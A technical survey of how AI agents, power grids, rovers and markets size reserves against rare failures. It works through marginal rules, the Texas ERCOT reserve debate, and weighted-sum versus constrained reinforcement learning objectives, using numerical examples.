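# Balancing routine reward against reserves for rare failures in AI agents

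## What a reserve is and why agents may hold too little

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings, acts, and then acts again based on the result. Some agents steer robots or schedule power stations, and many are now language models that carry out tasks with software tools. All of them work with limited resources, such as energy, money, computing time, or the attention of the people who check their work. An agent can use all of a resource on routine tasks, or it can keep some in reserve for when something breaks. Grid operators and insurers faced this choice long before AI agents did. Because the reserve looks like waste on almost every day, a system that learns to do well on ordinary days has a strong incentive to trim it.

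### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, gives the standard definitions. At each step the agent observes a state s, picks an action a, and receives a number, the reward. A policy, π(a | s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

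G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. Outcomes depend partly on chance, so the same policy produces different returns on different runs. The expected return is the probability-weighted average of those returns, and training normally aims to find the policy that maximizes it.

Routine reward is what the agent earns when nothing goes wrong. A rare failure is an event that seldom or never appears in the agent's data and causes a large loss when it happens. A reserve is capacity, energy, money, time or attention that the agent leaves unused so that it is available in a failure. If a failure requires more than the reserve can supply, the difference is the shortfall.

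A small example puts numbers on these. An agent has ten units of capacity a day, and each unit it uses earns 1. On one day in 200 a failure strikes and demands 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units, each number equally likely. Every unit that the agent cannot supply costs 600. The agent sets its reserve in the morning, before it knows what kind of day it will be, and idle units do not carry over to the next day. Write r for the reserve and D for the demand, with D = 0 on a day without a failure. The day's return is then

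(10 − r) − 600 × max(D − r, 0).

With two units in reserve, the agent earns 8 on an ordinary day. If a failure requires four units, the agent is two units short and the day's total is 8 − 1,200 = −1,192. Holding five units in reserve would cover any failure in the example but give up half the routine reward every day. For now, the chance of a failure stays at one in 200 whatever the agent does.

### What agents hold back

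Battery charge is the most literal reserve. Since October 2023, NASA's Perseverance rover has run a planner that reschedules its activities on board, without waiting for Earth. Parjan and Gaines (2024) explain in *In OBP We Trust* that operators can give the planner a minimum battery charge and a charge that must remain at handover. They also show that reserves can be too large. The older method fixed the schedule in advance from very cautious estimates, and on the Curiosity rover activities under-ran by 28% on average. The unused time and energy meant less science each Martian day. A flat percentage doesn't solve the problem, because the energy a rover needs to get home depends on where it is. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted rover, therefore ties the reserve to the route and rejects any plan that dips below it at any point, even if later sunshine would refill the battery.

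Electricity grids keep spare generating capacity, called an operating reserve. A common rule requires the reserve to be at least the output of the largest supplier plus a fraction of peak demand, so that losing any one plant doesn't cause a blackout. Part of the reserve is "spinning", meaning it comes from generators that are already connected to the grid and can raise their output at once. The rest comes from generators that have to start up first. Operators expect both types to reach their promised output within about ten minutes. In 2006, California's grid operator had a reserve of 6% of metered load, half of it spinning. Response time matters outside the power industry too, because a reserve is no help if it arrives after the damage is done.

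For an agent that runs a business, the reserve is cash. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) puts language models in charge of a simulated online business, where revenue sits in escrow for nine days and then waits for a withdrawal. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had settled. A large cash buffer protected against such bankruptcies but limited growth.

Language-model agents also spend tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and tool calls, such as web searches, and they may leave some unspent without meaning to. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, found that standard search agents lack "budget awareness". The agents stopped early with calls left, and raising the limit soon made no difference. Giving them a running count of what remained improved their accuracy under the same limits. Leftover calls are properly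 a reserve only when the agent keeps them for a purpose, such as checking an answer or backing out of a dead end.

Time can also be a reserve. An online service that promises to be available 99.99% of the time can be down for about 13 minutes a quarter, according to Google's *Being On-Call*. Engineers must detect, diagnose and repair failures within that time. Their attention is a reserve too, and Google limits how much of it is used. Engineers spend no more than 25% of their time on call, and should face at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because each takes about six hours to deal with fully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a similar capacity limit for people who approve the actions of AI agents. When the load exceeds that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

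But attention is of little use without skill, and skill fades. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) treats the ability to catch errors without automated help as a stock that shrinks unless practice and training replenish it. Google similarly wants each of its engineers on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who never work with a running system discover the gaps in their knowledge during an incident.

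A second controller can also be held in reserve. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the Simplex architecture to systems that contain deep learning. In this architecture, a high-performance controller without safety guarantees does the routine work, a simple safe controller serves as a backup, and a monitor switches between them. Lecture slides titled *Using simplicity to control complexity* cite the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated primary controller and an older secondary one based on the 747's. Besides requiring extra hardware, such a backup restricts the main controller, which must keep the system in conditions from which the simple one can still recover.

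### When maximising the average is enough

An agent can learn to keep a reserve without special instructions to be careful. For example, a robot that collects empty cans might earn one point per can and lose three points whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. When the charge is low, it can keep searching or drive back to recharge, which earns nothing. If the battery is likely enough to die during a search, recharging has the higher expected return, because the expected return from searching already includes the possible loss of three points.

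In general, an agent can evaluate holding back one unit as it would any other action. Doing so gives up a known amount of routine reward, and the expected benefit is the loss the unit would prevent multiplied by the chance that it will prevent it. If the agent's model includes every failure at its true probability, and its reward counts every loss at its true size, the policy that maximises expected return holds the reserve that is right on average. This is true even when failures are rare or severe, because a one-in-200 chance of losing 600 counts as an expected loss of 3.

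An agent can minimise its expected cost and still hold too small a reserve. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation that pays for every missed error receives better and better automated checkers and decides how much human skill to maintain. With the best checker, it catches 99.3% of errors in normal operation, gives up routine practice, and catches 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. The organisation's reasoning is correct, since the better checker does lower its total expected cost. Yet anyone who requires at least half of all errors to be caught during an outage would call its reserve of human skill far too small, and meeting that requirement would add about 15% to its costs. "Too little" can therefore mean less than the agent's true expected return would justify, which more accurate estimates can correct, or less than is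 required by a standard that the expected return doesn't include, which they cannot.

### Where the argument breaks

Rare failures are very likely to be missing from the data. In the example above, a 30-day record has an 86% chance of containing no failure, and an agent that learns from a record without failures will see no use for idle units. Missing failures can also lead training towards policies that fail. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines policies for a walking robot trained in a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts the robot's motion from recordings. None of the 10,000 recorded rows was a fall. In simulators rebuilt from those recordings, almost no episode ended in a fall, but the resulting policies fell in all 80 test episodes in a physics simulation because training had steered them towards situations where the simulator's errors favoured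 them.

Leaving failures out of training can also keep an agent from learning how to respond to them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers deleted every high-risk case from a medical agent's training examples. The agent never chose emergency treatment, even though its aggregate scores looked good. Later reinforcement learning could not be relied on to fix this, because an action the agent never tries can never earn a reward.

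An agent's training data may include a failure without reflecting how severe it is. This can happen when researchers clip rewards to a narrow range, as they often do to stabilise training. In the game studied in *Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress* (2018), clipping gave the same penalty of −1 to losing a ship (originally −100) and firing a missile (originally −2). Google DeepMind's *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) had already warned that clipping changes the objective and can lead to qualitatively different behaviour. Because clipping shrinks large losses the most, it weakens the agent's incentive to hold reserves against them.

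More often, the harm falls on someone else. Gan and Gan compare an organisation that bears all the harm from missed errors with one that bears 30% of it. With a checker of middling quality, the second keeps less than a quarter as much human skill and catches 23% of errors at the start of an outage, compared with 50% for the first. In the running example, an operator who pays 180 of the 600 for each missing unit and leaves the rest to customers will hold a smaller reserve than those customers would want, and better forecasting will not close that gap.

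Short horizons discourage agents from holding reserves that take time to build, such as skill, cash and trained staff. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a loss 200 days away carries about 13% of its full weight, while the cost of preparing for it today counts almost in full. Discounting makes no difference in the running example, where the cost and benefit of an idle unit fall on the same day. Gan and Gan describe a case where a tenth of current skill disappears each period and new training first helps in the fourth period after an outage begins. To keep skill from falling below 1 before then, the organisation has to start with 1.372. Gan and Gan therefore do not count a promise to retrain as a reserve.

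Two policies can have the same average reward but very different worst losses. Suppose policy A earns 7 every day, while policy B earns 10 on 199 days and loses 590 on the 200th. Both average exactly 7, so they rank equally on expected return. That ranking may be right for an owner who has a thousand such agents and enough money to absorb the losses, but it is clearly wrong for a single agent that cannot survive a loss of 590. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the expected value averages over infinitely many runs of a policy, while one agent goes through only one run.

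When gains and losses multiply, the expected outcome can grow while almost every player loses. For example, if a stake grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails, its expected value rises 5% per toss. But one head and one tail together leave 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original, so over many tosses almost every player's stake shrinks towards zero. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) analyses a coin-toss game with this property and warns that maximising expected value in such settings may produce policies with negative long-term growth. Keeping part of the stake in reserve lowers the expected gain but may allow the player to keep playing.

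There are limits to what a designer can fix by writing a better reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single-number reward that depends on the present situation but not on the history cannot express most tasks with several objectives or with an aversion to risk. A designer can get around some of these limits by enlarging what counts as the present situation. Farhi, who wants to maximise the probability that the return reaches a threshold, adds the amount still needed to the state, and ordinary reinforcement learning methods then apply. However, this makes the problem bigger to learn, and somebody still has to choose the threshold.

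Finally, the agent's behaviour may change the failure rate. An agent that runs its equipment harder because it has a reserve, or relies on a checker until nobody can work without it, changes the odds its designer assumed. These failures are endogenous, and a reserve sized for a fixed failure rate can be too small for them.

### The order of decisions

Someone who designs an agent with these problems in mind has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

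1. Which failures count, what resource each one demands, and who pays for a shortfall.
2. How often the failures come and how large they are, including those the data have never shown.
3. Whether the agent's own behaviour changes those numbers.
4. Whether to guard against the average loss, the worst outcomes or a breach of some minimum standard.
5. Whether protection enters the agent's objective as a price on shortfall or as a limit it must respect.
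6. How much to hold, when to spend it and how to rebuild it.
7. When a fallback controller should take over.

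## How much reserve is worth holding

One way to size a reserve is to add units one at a time and stop when the next unit would cost more than it saves. Write p for the probability of a failure on a given day, D for the number of units the failure demands, c for the cost of each missing unit, and h for what a unit earns in routine use. If the agent already holds k − 1 units, the kth unit helps only when a failure happens and demands at least k units. It is worth holding as long as

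p × P(D ≥ k | failure) × c > h.

The left side is the expected loss the unit prevents, and the right side is the routine reward the agent gives up to hold it. The chance that a failure requires the kth unit never rises as k grows. So if h is the same for every unit, the agent can stop at the first unit that isn't worth holding, because no later unit will be either.

In the running example, the probability of failure is 1 in 200 and the loss is 600 per missing unit, so p × c = 3. Every failure requires the first unit, so holding it prevents an expected loss of 3 a day and gives up 1 in routine reward. Four in five failures require the second unit, so it is worth 2.4. Each further unit is worth 0.6 less, down to 0.6 for the fifth. The table gives the results, along with the expected return if either the probability or the loss per missing unit were halved or doubled.

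| Units in reserve | Expected loss prevented by the last unit | Expected daily return | Return if p or c is halved | Return if p or c is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 5.5 | −8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent does best by holding four units in reserve. This takes 40% of its routine reward, and on one day in a thousand a failure will still require a fifth unit and the agent will lose 600. Holding a fifth unit would sacrifice more reward, on average, than it saves.

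Halving either the probability or the cost of a failure reduces the best reserve to two units, and doubling either raises it to five. The two have the same effect because only their product matters. The answer is fairly stable near the original figures, since four units remain the best choice for any failure rate between one in 240 and one in 120. Larger errors reduce earnings, and underestimating the risk reduces them more than overestimating it. An agent that plans for the halved figures when the doubled ones are true holds two units and earns 0.8 a day instead of 5. An agent that makes the opposite mistake holds five units and earns 5 a day instead of 6.2. The rate of a rare failure is usually not well known, so this difference is a reason to lean towards the larger reserve.

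The rule also shows how far an agent's choice of reserve can shift when others bear part of the loss. If the operator pays only 180 of the 600 lost for each missing unit, p × c is 0.9, which is less than the 1 that a unit earns, so the operator will hold no reserve. The system then returns 1 a day after customers' losses are included, when it could return 5.4.

Adding units one at a time works only if each unit does some good by itself. Suppose every failure causes a loss of 1,800 unless the agent can supply all five units at once. The first unit alone prevents nothing, so the rule would stop at zero units, with an expected return of 1, even though holding all five would give an expected return of 5. Many reserves work this way, such as a backup controller or enough battery charge to get home, so a designer has to compare whole packages rather than single units.

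### The same rule in shops and airlines

Inventory theory calls this the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller must decide each morning how many papers to buy before knowing how many customers will come, and unsold papers are worthless by evening. The seller should buy one more paper as long as the chance of selling it is greater than the purchase price divided by the sale price. For reserves, the purchase price becomes the routine earnings of a unit, h, and the sale price becomes the loss from being one unit short, c. The agent should hold another unit as long as the chance of needing it that day is greater than h/c, which is one in 600 in the example. The chance of needing a fourth unit is one in 500 and the chance of needing a fifth is one in 1,000, so the agent should hold four.

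Airlines do something similar when they hold seats for travellers who book late and pay full fare. Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC published a rule for this in 1972. The airline should refuse a discount booking if the discount fare is lower than the full fare multiplied by the chance of selling that seat at full fare. With fares of 100 and 400, it holds the seat if that chance is above one in four. The discount fare corresponds to the routine reward, and the held seat to the reserve.

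The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, but the agent's chance is harder to estimate. A shop or an airline needs to know whether a chance is above or below a quarter or a half, which it can learn from a few months of sales. An agent with the numbers above has to distinguish one in 500 from one in 1,000, and a few months of operation will provide little evidence for that.

### Fixed rules on power grids

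That may be why grid operators have mostly sized their reserves without using probabilities. American reliability standards require at least enough reserve to cover the largest single loss, a rule known as N-1. Mieth, Dvorkin and Ortega-Vazquez (2021) describe what operators add to this minimum in *Risk-Aware Dimensioning and Procurement of Contingency Reserve*. New England keeps additional 30-minute reserve equal to half of its second-largest possible loss. New York requires its 10-minute and 30-minute reserves together to reach 150% of its largest possible loss.

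A rule like this is easy to check, and nobody has to defend an estimate of how often plants fail. But it requires the same reserve whether the largest plant fails once a year or once a century. In the running example, it would require five units at any failure rate, which is right when failures occur on one day in 100 but one too many when they occur on one day in 200.

Mieth and colleagues measure risk by expected energy not served: the demand that would go unmet after an outage, multiplied by the probability of that outage. If other plants can make up for the loss of a generator, that outage adds nothing to the risk, however large the generator is. Their method starts from the schedule that an operator would produce anyway and then repeats a few steps:

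1. Schedule the plants and reserves at the lowest cost under the usual requirements.
2. Simulate each outage, let the remaining plants respond within their limits, and record any demand that they can't meet.
3. Weight each result by the outage's probability and add them up.
4. If the total is too high, work out how much of each plant's reserve the simulated outages called on, and reschedule so that the power lines have room for those flows.

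The researchers tested this on a standard model grid with 73 nodes, 120 lines and 73 conventional generators, over one simulated day. They cut line capacity to 80% to make the problem harder. In all six versions of the test, expected unserved energy fell to practically zero within nine rounds. Operating cost rose by only 0.01–0.03% from a base of $3.72 million, or roughly $400 to $1,100 for the day.

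The total reserve barely changed, staying between 0.6% below and 0.5% above its starting level. The improvement came almost entirely from moving reserve away from a few large locations and spreading it across the grid. The test is therefore good evidence that placement matters, at least on this model, but it provides little evidence about the best total. Every run continued until the risk had almost vanished, whereas under the marginal rule it would normally stop earlier, once removing more risk cost more than it was worth.

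### Reserves that cannot arrive

Mieth and colleagues improved deliverability, which is a reserve's ability to reach the place where a failure happens, in time and in working order. Spare capacity behind a congested power line counts towards the total reserve, but it can't reach customers on the other side. Some operators divide the grid into zones and require reserve in each one, but they may update those zones only every few months or once a year, while congestion changes through the day.

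A reserve can also fail because whatever caused the emergency has disabled it too. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Reserve Procurement* (Herre, Pinson and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) proposes a market in which suppliers state how likely their reserve is to be available. In its example, one supplier offers 100 MW at 99% reliability for $100 per megawatt, and two others offer the same amount at 98% and 95% for $55 and $40. Buying from both of the cheaper suppliers costs $95 for each megawatt needed and is more reliable than buying from the first. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so at least one delivers 99.9% of the time.

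That calculation relies on Herre and colleagues' stated assumption that the two suppliers fail independently. Suppose instead that each supplier is as reliable as before, but on one day in 100 a storm knocks out both. The chance of having neither is then slightly over 1%, ten times the original figure. Storms are also when a grid is most likely to need its reserve. Mieth and colleagues assume that gas plants have 40% of their unplanned outages during two weeks of bad weather a year, which makes their outage rate in those weeks about ten times the annual average.

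The marginal rule can account for this by multiplying each unit's value by the chance that the unit will work during a failure, which can be much lower than its reliability on an ordinary day. In the running example, suppose that one failure in five also disables the entire reserve. The fourth unit is then worth 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, just under its cost, so the best reserve falls to three units and the expected return to 3.76. If each unit instead has an independent one-in-five chance of breaking down, the best reserve is still four units and the expected return is about 4.3, because working units can partly make up for broken ones.

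Adding more of the same reserve therefore protects poorly against a shared cause of failure. The money is better spent on something that fails for different reasons. When a language-model agent's provider is down, a large balance of unused tokens doesn't help, and neither does a backup agent that runs on the same provider.

### Putting a price on each megawatt

Under a fixed requirement, the last megawatt needed to meet it counts as essential and the next one as worthless. A reserve demand curve instead lowers the value of each additional megawatt gradually. Potomac Economics, which monitors several American electricity markets, says the price of reserve at a given shortage should equal the value of lost load multiplied by the probability of losing load at that shortage. The value of lost load is the estimated cost to consumers of an involuntary power cut. If that cost is $5,000 per megawatt-hour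 and the probability is 2%, another megawatt of reserve is worth $100 for that hour.

This is the left side of the marginal rule, calculated at every level of reserve. In the running example, the curve would have the values 3, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6. Hogan (2013), in *Electricity Scarcity Pricing Through Operating Reserves*, argued that real-time electricity prices were too low to encourage investment, and that a curve built from first principles would correct them and improve reliability. The price of energy itself also has to rise during a shortage, because each megawatt that someone generates or saves lets another megawatt return to reserve.

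The right side of the rule also changes, because what a megawatt could earn by generating depends on the energy price, which can be many times higher on a hot evening than at noon. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the grid operator that serves about 90% of the state's electricity demand, now repeats the comparison every five minutes. Until late 2025, it fixed most reserve assignments a day ahead. Potomac Economics' *2024 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2025) explains that the real-time market could not use those reserves until an operator released them manually. The firm, which is the state's independent market monitor, estimated that the way ERCOT bought and released one type of reserve added almost $1 billion to real-time market costs in 2024. It said many of the shortages behind those costs were artificial, because the capacity existed but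 the market could not use it.

On 5 December 2025, ERCOT switched to real-time co-optimisation, in which one calculation assigns each available megawatt to energy or reserve. According to Drake (2026), in *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*, the calculation compares the value of these two uses under current conditions for every plant that can adjust its output. Suppose a plant can generate for $20 per megawatt-hour and energy sells for $50. Generating earns it $30, so it should stay in reserve only if the reserve price is above $30. When clouds reduce solar output, the system can immediately draw on its reserves and accept a reserve shortage at a price set by the demand curves. Under the old design, an operator usually had to step in.

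Texas has separate curves for different types of reserve because a megawatt that arrives in seconds is a different product from one that takes half an hour. According to ERCOT's *Real-Time 101* (2026), the fastest type includes resources that respond fully within 15 cycles of alternating current (a quarter of a second). "Contingency reserve" must arrive within ten minutes and be able to last an hour. "Non-spinning reserve" must arrive within 30 minutes and be able to last four hours.

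### What happened in Texas

On launch day, ERCOT (2025) projected savings of more than $1 billion a year. Four months later, Collins (2026) told ERCOT's board in *Commercial Markets Update* that the new system was achieving its intended outcomes. The real-time market often assigned reserves to different plants from those chosen the day before, and it resolved some shortages that had appeared in the day-ahead market. Batteries took a larger share of contingency reserve and a slightly smaller share of non-spinning reserve, where the four-hour requirement favours plants with fuel. Fewer power lines reached their limits in December and January than in November. February was the first month in more than two years in which ERCOT did not have to order any plant to run outside the market.

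These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the change itself achieved. February was mild, and Collins attributes that month's lower congestion to the weather and ample supply. The update also gives no estimate of the money saved so far.

The monitor had supported co-optimisation but objected to the curves. Their design dates from 2019, when the chair of the Texas utility commission asked for curves that would reproduce the prices of an older, single reserve curve. Basaran (2025), in *Staff's response to the 2024 State of the Market Report*, recounts this history and says that the monitor formally raised the issue with the commission's staff in July 2024. Officials had adjusted the older curve over the years to give generators enough revenue and to protect consumers from extreme prices. The monitor said that, as a result, the new curves did not tie the price of each type of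 reserve to how much it reduced risk. It wanted each curve to slope down to zero at the point where more reserve no longer made the grid safer. The commission's staff stayed neutral because they wanted data from actual operation first, and they considered dropping the link to the old curve a policy decision that needed a formal rulemaking.

In the February 2026 *Independent Market Monitor (IMM) Report*, McDonald (2026), who directs the monitoring team, told ERCOT's board that the market was buying more non-spinning reserve than planned and still paying a shortage price for it. This slow reserve often cost more than the faster types, perhaps partly because the four-hour requirement limits how much batteries can supply. McDonald recommended ending the curve at the planned amount for now and redesigning it later. In a later update, Collins said the system can make these extra purchases "when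 it is economic to do so".

In principle, both could be right. Reserve beyond the planned amount can have value, and it is worth buying if capacity is cheap enough. In the running example, the fifth unit is worth 0.6 a day, so it isn't worth holding at a cost of 1. But that argument holds only if the curve reflects the real reduction in risk, and the monitor complained that this one doesn't.

### Why the experts still disagree on the amount

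The planned amount is also in dispute. The Independent Market Monitor's *Comments on ERCOT’s 2026 AS Methodology* (2025) calculated that an average of about 3.6 gigawatts of contingency and non-spinning reserve would meet a one-in-ten reliability standard. ERCOT had proposed 8.3 gigawatts, and the monitor said more than 3 gigawatts of this would have no reliability value.

By then ERCOT had developed a probabilistic model for sizing these reserves, as the monitor had recommended. The two sides agreed to use probabilities but still disagreed about the result because they used different assumptions. McDonald (2026), in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*, lists the choices that matter. One is how many hours ahead operators must rely on a forecast. Another is whether the event to avoid is an actual power cut or only an official warning that conditions are tight. The others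 are how much of the energy in batteries to count, and how much of the spare capacity in plants that nobody is paying to stand by. Each cautious choice raises the target, and several together can raise it a great deal.

McDonald argued that the present targets are too high, citing Texas's ample spare capacity. The amount ready to respond rose from an average of about 5,000 MW between 2016 and 2022 to over 11,000 MW in 2025, mostly because of new solar plants and batteries. It had not fallen below 3,000 MW since 2023. Shortage payments averaged two cents per megawatt-hour in 2025, the lowest since the old curve began, and stayed minimal after the switch to co-optimisation. McDonald also warned that excess reserves push energy prices down, which weakens the incentive to build plants the state will need later.

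ERCOT disagreed. In *Preliminary Response to IMM 2025 State of the Markets Report*, Collins (2026) said that this measure of spare capacity no longer accurately showed how tight the system was. According to McDonald, ERCOT reasoned that wind and sunshine are unreliable and batteries run out. McDonald replies that if these risks were substantial, shortages would have become more common, but they have become much rarer.

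The monitor's reply is convincing for everyday risks, such as a cloudy afternoon or a bad forecast, which happen often enough for a few years of data to reveal a problem. It is much weaker for something like Winter Storm Uri, which caused days of power cuts in Texas in February 2021, because a few years would probably pass without such a storm whether or not the grid was ready for one. In its report on 2024, the monitor concedes that batteries may be of little use in a long freeze if they run down early. But the risk of a long freeze doesn't justify 8.3 gigawatts of the present reserves either, since reserves that last one or four hours could not supply the state through several days of cold.

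## Combining reward and protection in one objective

The designer of an AI agent can state how much protection matters by requiring a set amount, as a fixed reserve requirement does, or by assigning a value to each additional unit of protection, as a reserve demand curve does. The designer can also put protection ahead of reward until protection reaches a set level, or work out the best available combinations of the two and let a person choose.

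All four methods start from the same list of options. For each reserve in the running example, the table gives the routine reward and the expected shortfall on a day with a failure. The last column gives the weights for which a weighted sum, the first method below, selects that option.

| Units in reserve | Routine reward | Expected shortfall on a failure day | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
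| 0 | 10 | 3 | below 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 1 to 1.25 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.2 | 1.25 to 1.67 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.6 | 1.67 to 2.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.2 | 2.5 to 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | above 5 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on both reward and protection and better on one of them. Holding six units would earn 4 with no shortfall. Holding five earns more, also with no shortfall, so it dominates holding six. None of the options in the table dominates another, and together they form the Pareto front, where more reward always means less protection. The figures don't depend on how often failures happen, because the shortfall is an average over failure days only. The failure rate matters when someone decides how much weight to give a shortfall.

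### A price on shortfall

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

score = R − λS.

Here R is the routine reward, S is the expected shortfall and λ is the weight on shortfall. Combining several objectives into one number is called scalarisation, and this version is a weighted sum. If λ is the failure rate times the loss from each missing unit, which is 3 in the running example, the score equals the expected daily return and four units are best, as before.

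Four units is also the best choice at any other weight between 2.5 and 5. Going from three units to four lowers reward by 1 and shortfall by 0.4, so it is worthwhile if the weight on shortfall is at least 1/0.4 = 2.5. Going from four to five lowers reward by another 1 but shortfall by only 0.2, so it is worthwhile only if the weight is above 1/0.2 = 5.

A weighted sum works with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. As long as both objectives have positive weight, no other option can improve on the chosen one in one objective without doing worse in the other. The method suits losses of known size that the owner would accept in exchange for more reward. But the level of protection changes with the value of routine work. If each unit of capacity starts earning 2 instead of 1, an agent with the same weight of 3 cuts its reserve from four units to two. That is correct if a missing unit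 still causes a loss of 600, but it is a problem if the operator has promised customers a certain level of protection.

Adding objectives together can also make them harder to learn. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) found that objectives pulled the policy in opposing directions in 36–53% of training steps on simulated control tasks. Combining them before the update cancelled up to 65% of the learning signal. The paper's method keeps a separate estimate for each objective and applies the weights last.

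### A limit on shortfall

The alternative to a price is a limit:

maximise R, subject to S ≤ d.

When the agent makes a series of decisions, this becomes a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's task, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version typically maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost below a threshold, as *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch et al., 2025) explains. In the running example, the agent holds four units under a limit of 0.2, even if routine work doubles in value.

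Many algorithms enforce the limit by turning it back into a price and adjusting that price during training. They maximise R − λ(S − d) and update the weight, now called a Lagrange multiplier, after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(S − d)),

where η is a small step size. The price rises when the shortfall is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Suppose the shortfall limit is 0.5, which no single reserve in the table matches. While the multiplier is just under 2.5, the agent holds three units, and the shortfall of 0.6 exceeds the limit, so the multiplier rises. Above 2.5, the agent holds four units and the shortfall drops to 0.2, so the multiplier falls. Each step down is three times as large as a step up, so the agent spends three-quarters of the rounds at three units. Its average shortfall is then exactly 0.5 and its average reward is 6.75. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost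 Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) prove that long-run averages follow this pattern in general, under standard assumptions. The corners of the Pareto front are policies that never randomise, and each edge is a mixture of two neighbouring policies that differ in just one state.

The multiplier is also the shadow price of protection, which is the routine reward given up to tighten the limit by one unit. At a limit of 0.5 the shadow price is 2.5, so tightening the limit to 0.4 reduces routine reward by 0.25. At a limit of exactly 0.2, the shadow price depends on the direction. Loosening the limit slightly increases reward at a rate of 2.5 per unit of shortfall, while tightening it reduces reward at a rate of 5 per unit. Any number between the two is a valid shadow price at that corner, which is why a range of weights selects four units. *DARC* (2026) includes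 a proof of a related result for language models: if the solution to a constrained problem lies on the outward-curving part of the front, some weight selects it as well.

The designer can use shadow prices to check a limit. Dividing a shadow price by the failure rate gives the monetary cost that the limit implies for each missing unit. At one failure in 200 days, a limit of 0.2 implies a cost between 500 and 1,000, and allowing no shortfall implies at least 1,000. If the operator thinks the real cost is 100, either limit is too strict.

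Sharpless and colleagues object that Lagrangian methods need intricate reward design and tuning. They propose judging each run by its extremes instead of its totals. A run's score is the lower of its best reward and its worst safety margin, and it is positive only if the agent reaches its goal and never enters a hazard. The agent must track both values during the run. On simulated control tasks, this produced safer and faster behaviour than Lagrangian methods with little or no tuning. However, the theory assumes that the outcome of each action is certain, so it doesn't show how much to hold in reserve against a failure with a one-in-200 chance.

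### Paying a battery to stay charged

Rewards for protection can have uneven effects. Tapia, Castellano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reachability of Energy Storage Arbitrage*, simulated a battery that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. The battery holds up to 10 MWh, starts the day half full and is supposed to end it with 5–7 MWh in case the grid needs help. To make it stop trading while it could still meet that target, the researchers added a reward for each hour it spent preserving its charge. They tested three controllers on 438 days of prices from PJM, a large American grid operator, with rewards from $0 to $15 an hour.

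One controller optimised over a set of past price scenarios and had to meet the target range with a chosen probability. It stopped trading at hour 13 when the reward was $3–7, at hour 5 when it was $8–11, and at hour 1 above that. Another used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. It traded until about hour 23 at rewards up to roughly $11, but stopped within the first two hours at higher rewards. An operator who raised the reward by a dollar might therefore see no change, or see the battery stop trading almost entirely. The running example also jumps, from three units at a weight of 2.4 to four at 2.6, but the battery's jumps are much larger.

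The Q-learning controller was also sensitive to the penalty for missing the target. When the researchers raised the penalty factor from 10 to 1,000, its stopping time at a reward of $5 moved from hour 23 to hour 1. The stopping time of the third controller, which learned its price forecasts and trading decisions together, varied much less, between about hours 15 and 18.

Yet both learned controllers tended to finish with only about 3–4 MWh, below the target range. This may be partly because they are rewarded for hours without trading even when the battery holds too little energy. Rewarding them for keeping the stored energy within the range would be closer to what the grid needs.

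The profit figures also need careful reading because they include the preservation reward. With a reward of $15 an hour, the Q-learning controller made $360, more than twice its profit with no reward, but all of it was payment for not trading for 24 hours. The study is good evidence that such a reward changes a battery's behaviour, but not that protection recovers its cost or that the reserve will be available when needed.

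### When protection comes in lumps

Some forms of protection do little unless they are complete. Suppose an agent can choose no protection, partial protection or full protection. The routine rewards are 10, 7 and 5, and the chances that a failure goes uncontained are 1, 0.7 and 0. No option is better than another on both measures. If the agent maximizes a weighted sum, calculated as the reward minus a weight times the chance of an uncontained failure, it prefers partial protection to none only if the weight is above 10, and to full protection only if the weight is below about 2.9. No weight meets both conditions, so the agent never chooses partial protection.

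This happens because the front bends inwards at the middle option. In *The Operable Pareto Front*, Liao, Feng and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that a weighted sum can select only points on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the options. They expect such gaps in their own problem, scheduling a fleet of drones, partly because it involves yes-or-no decisions.

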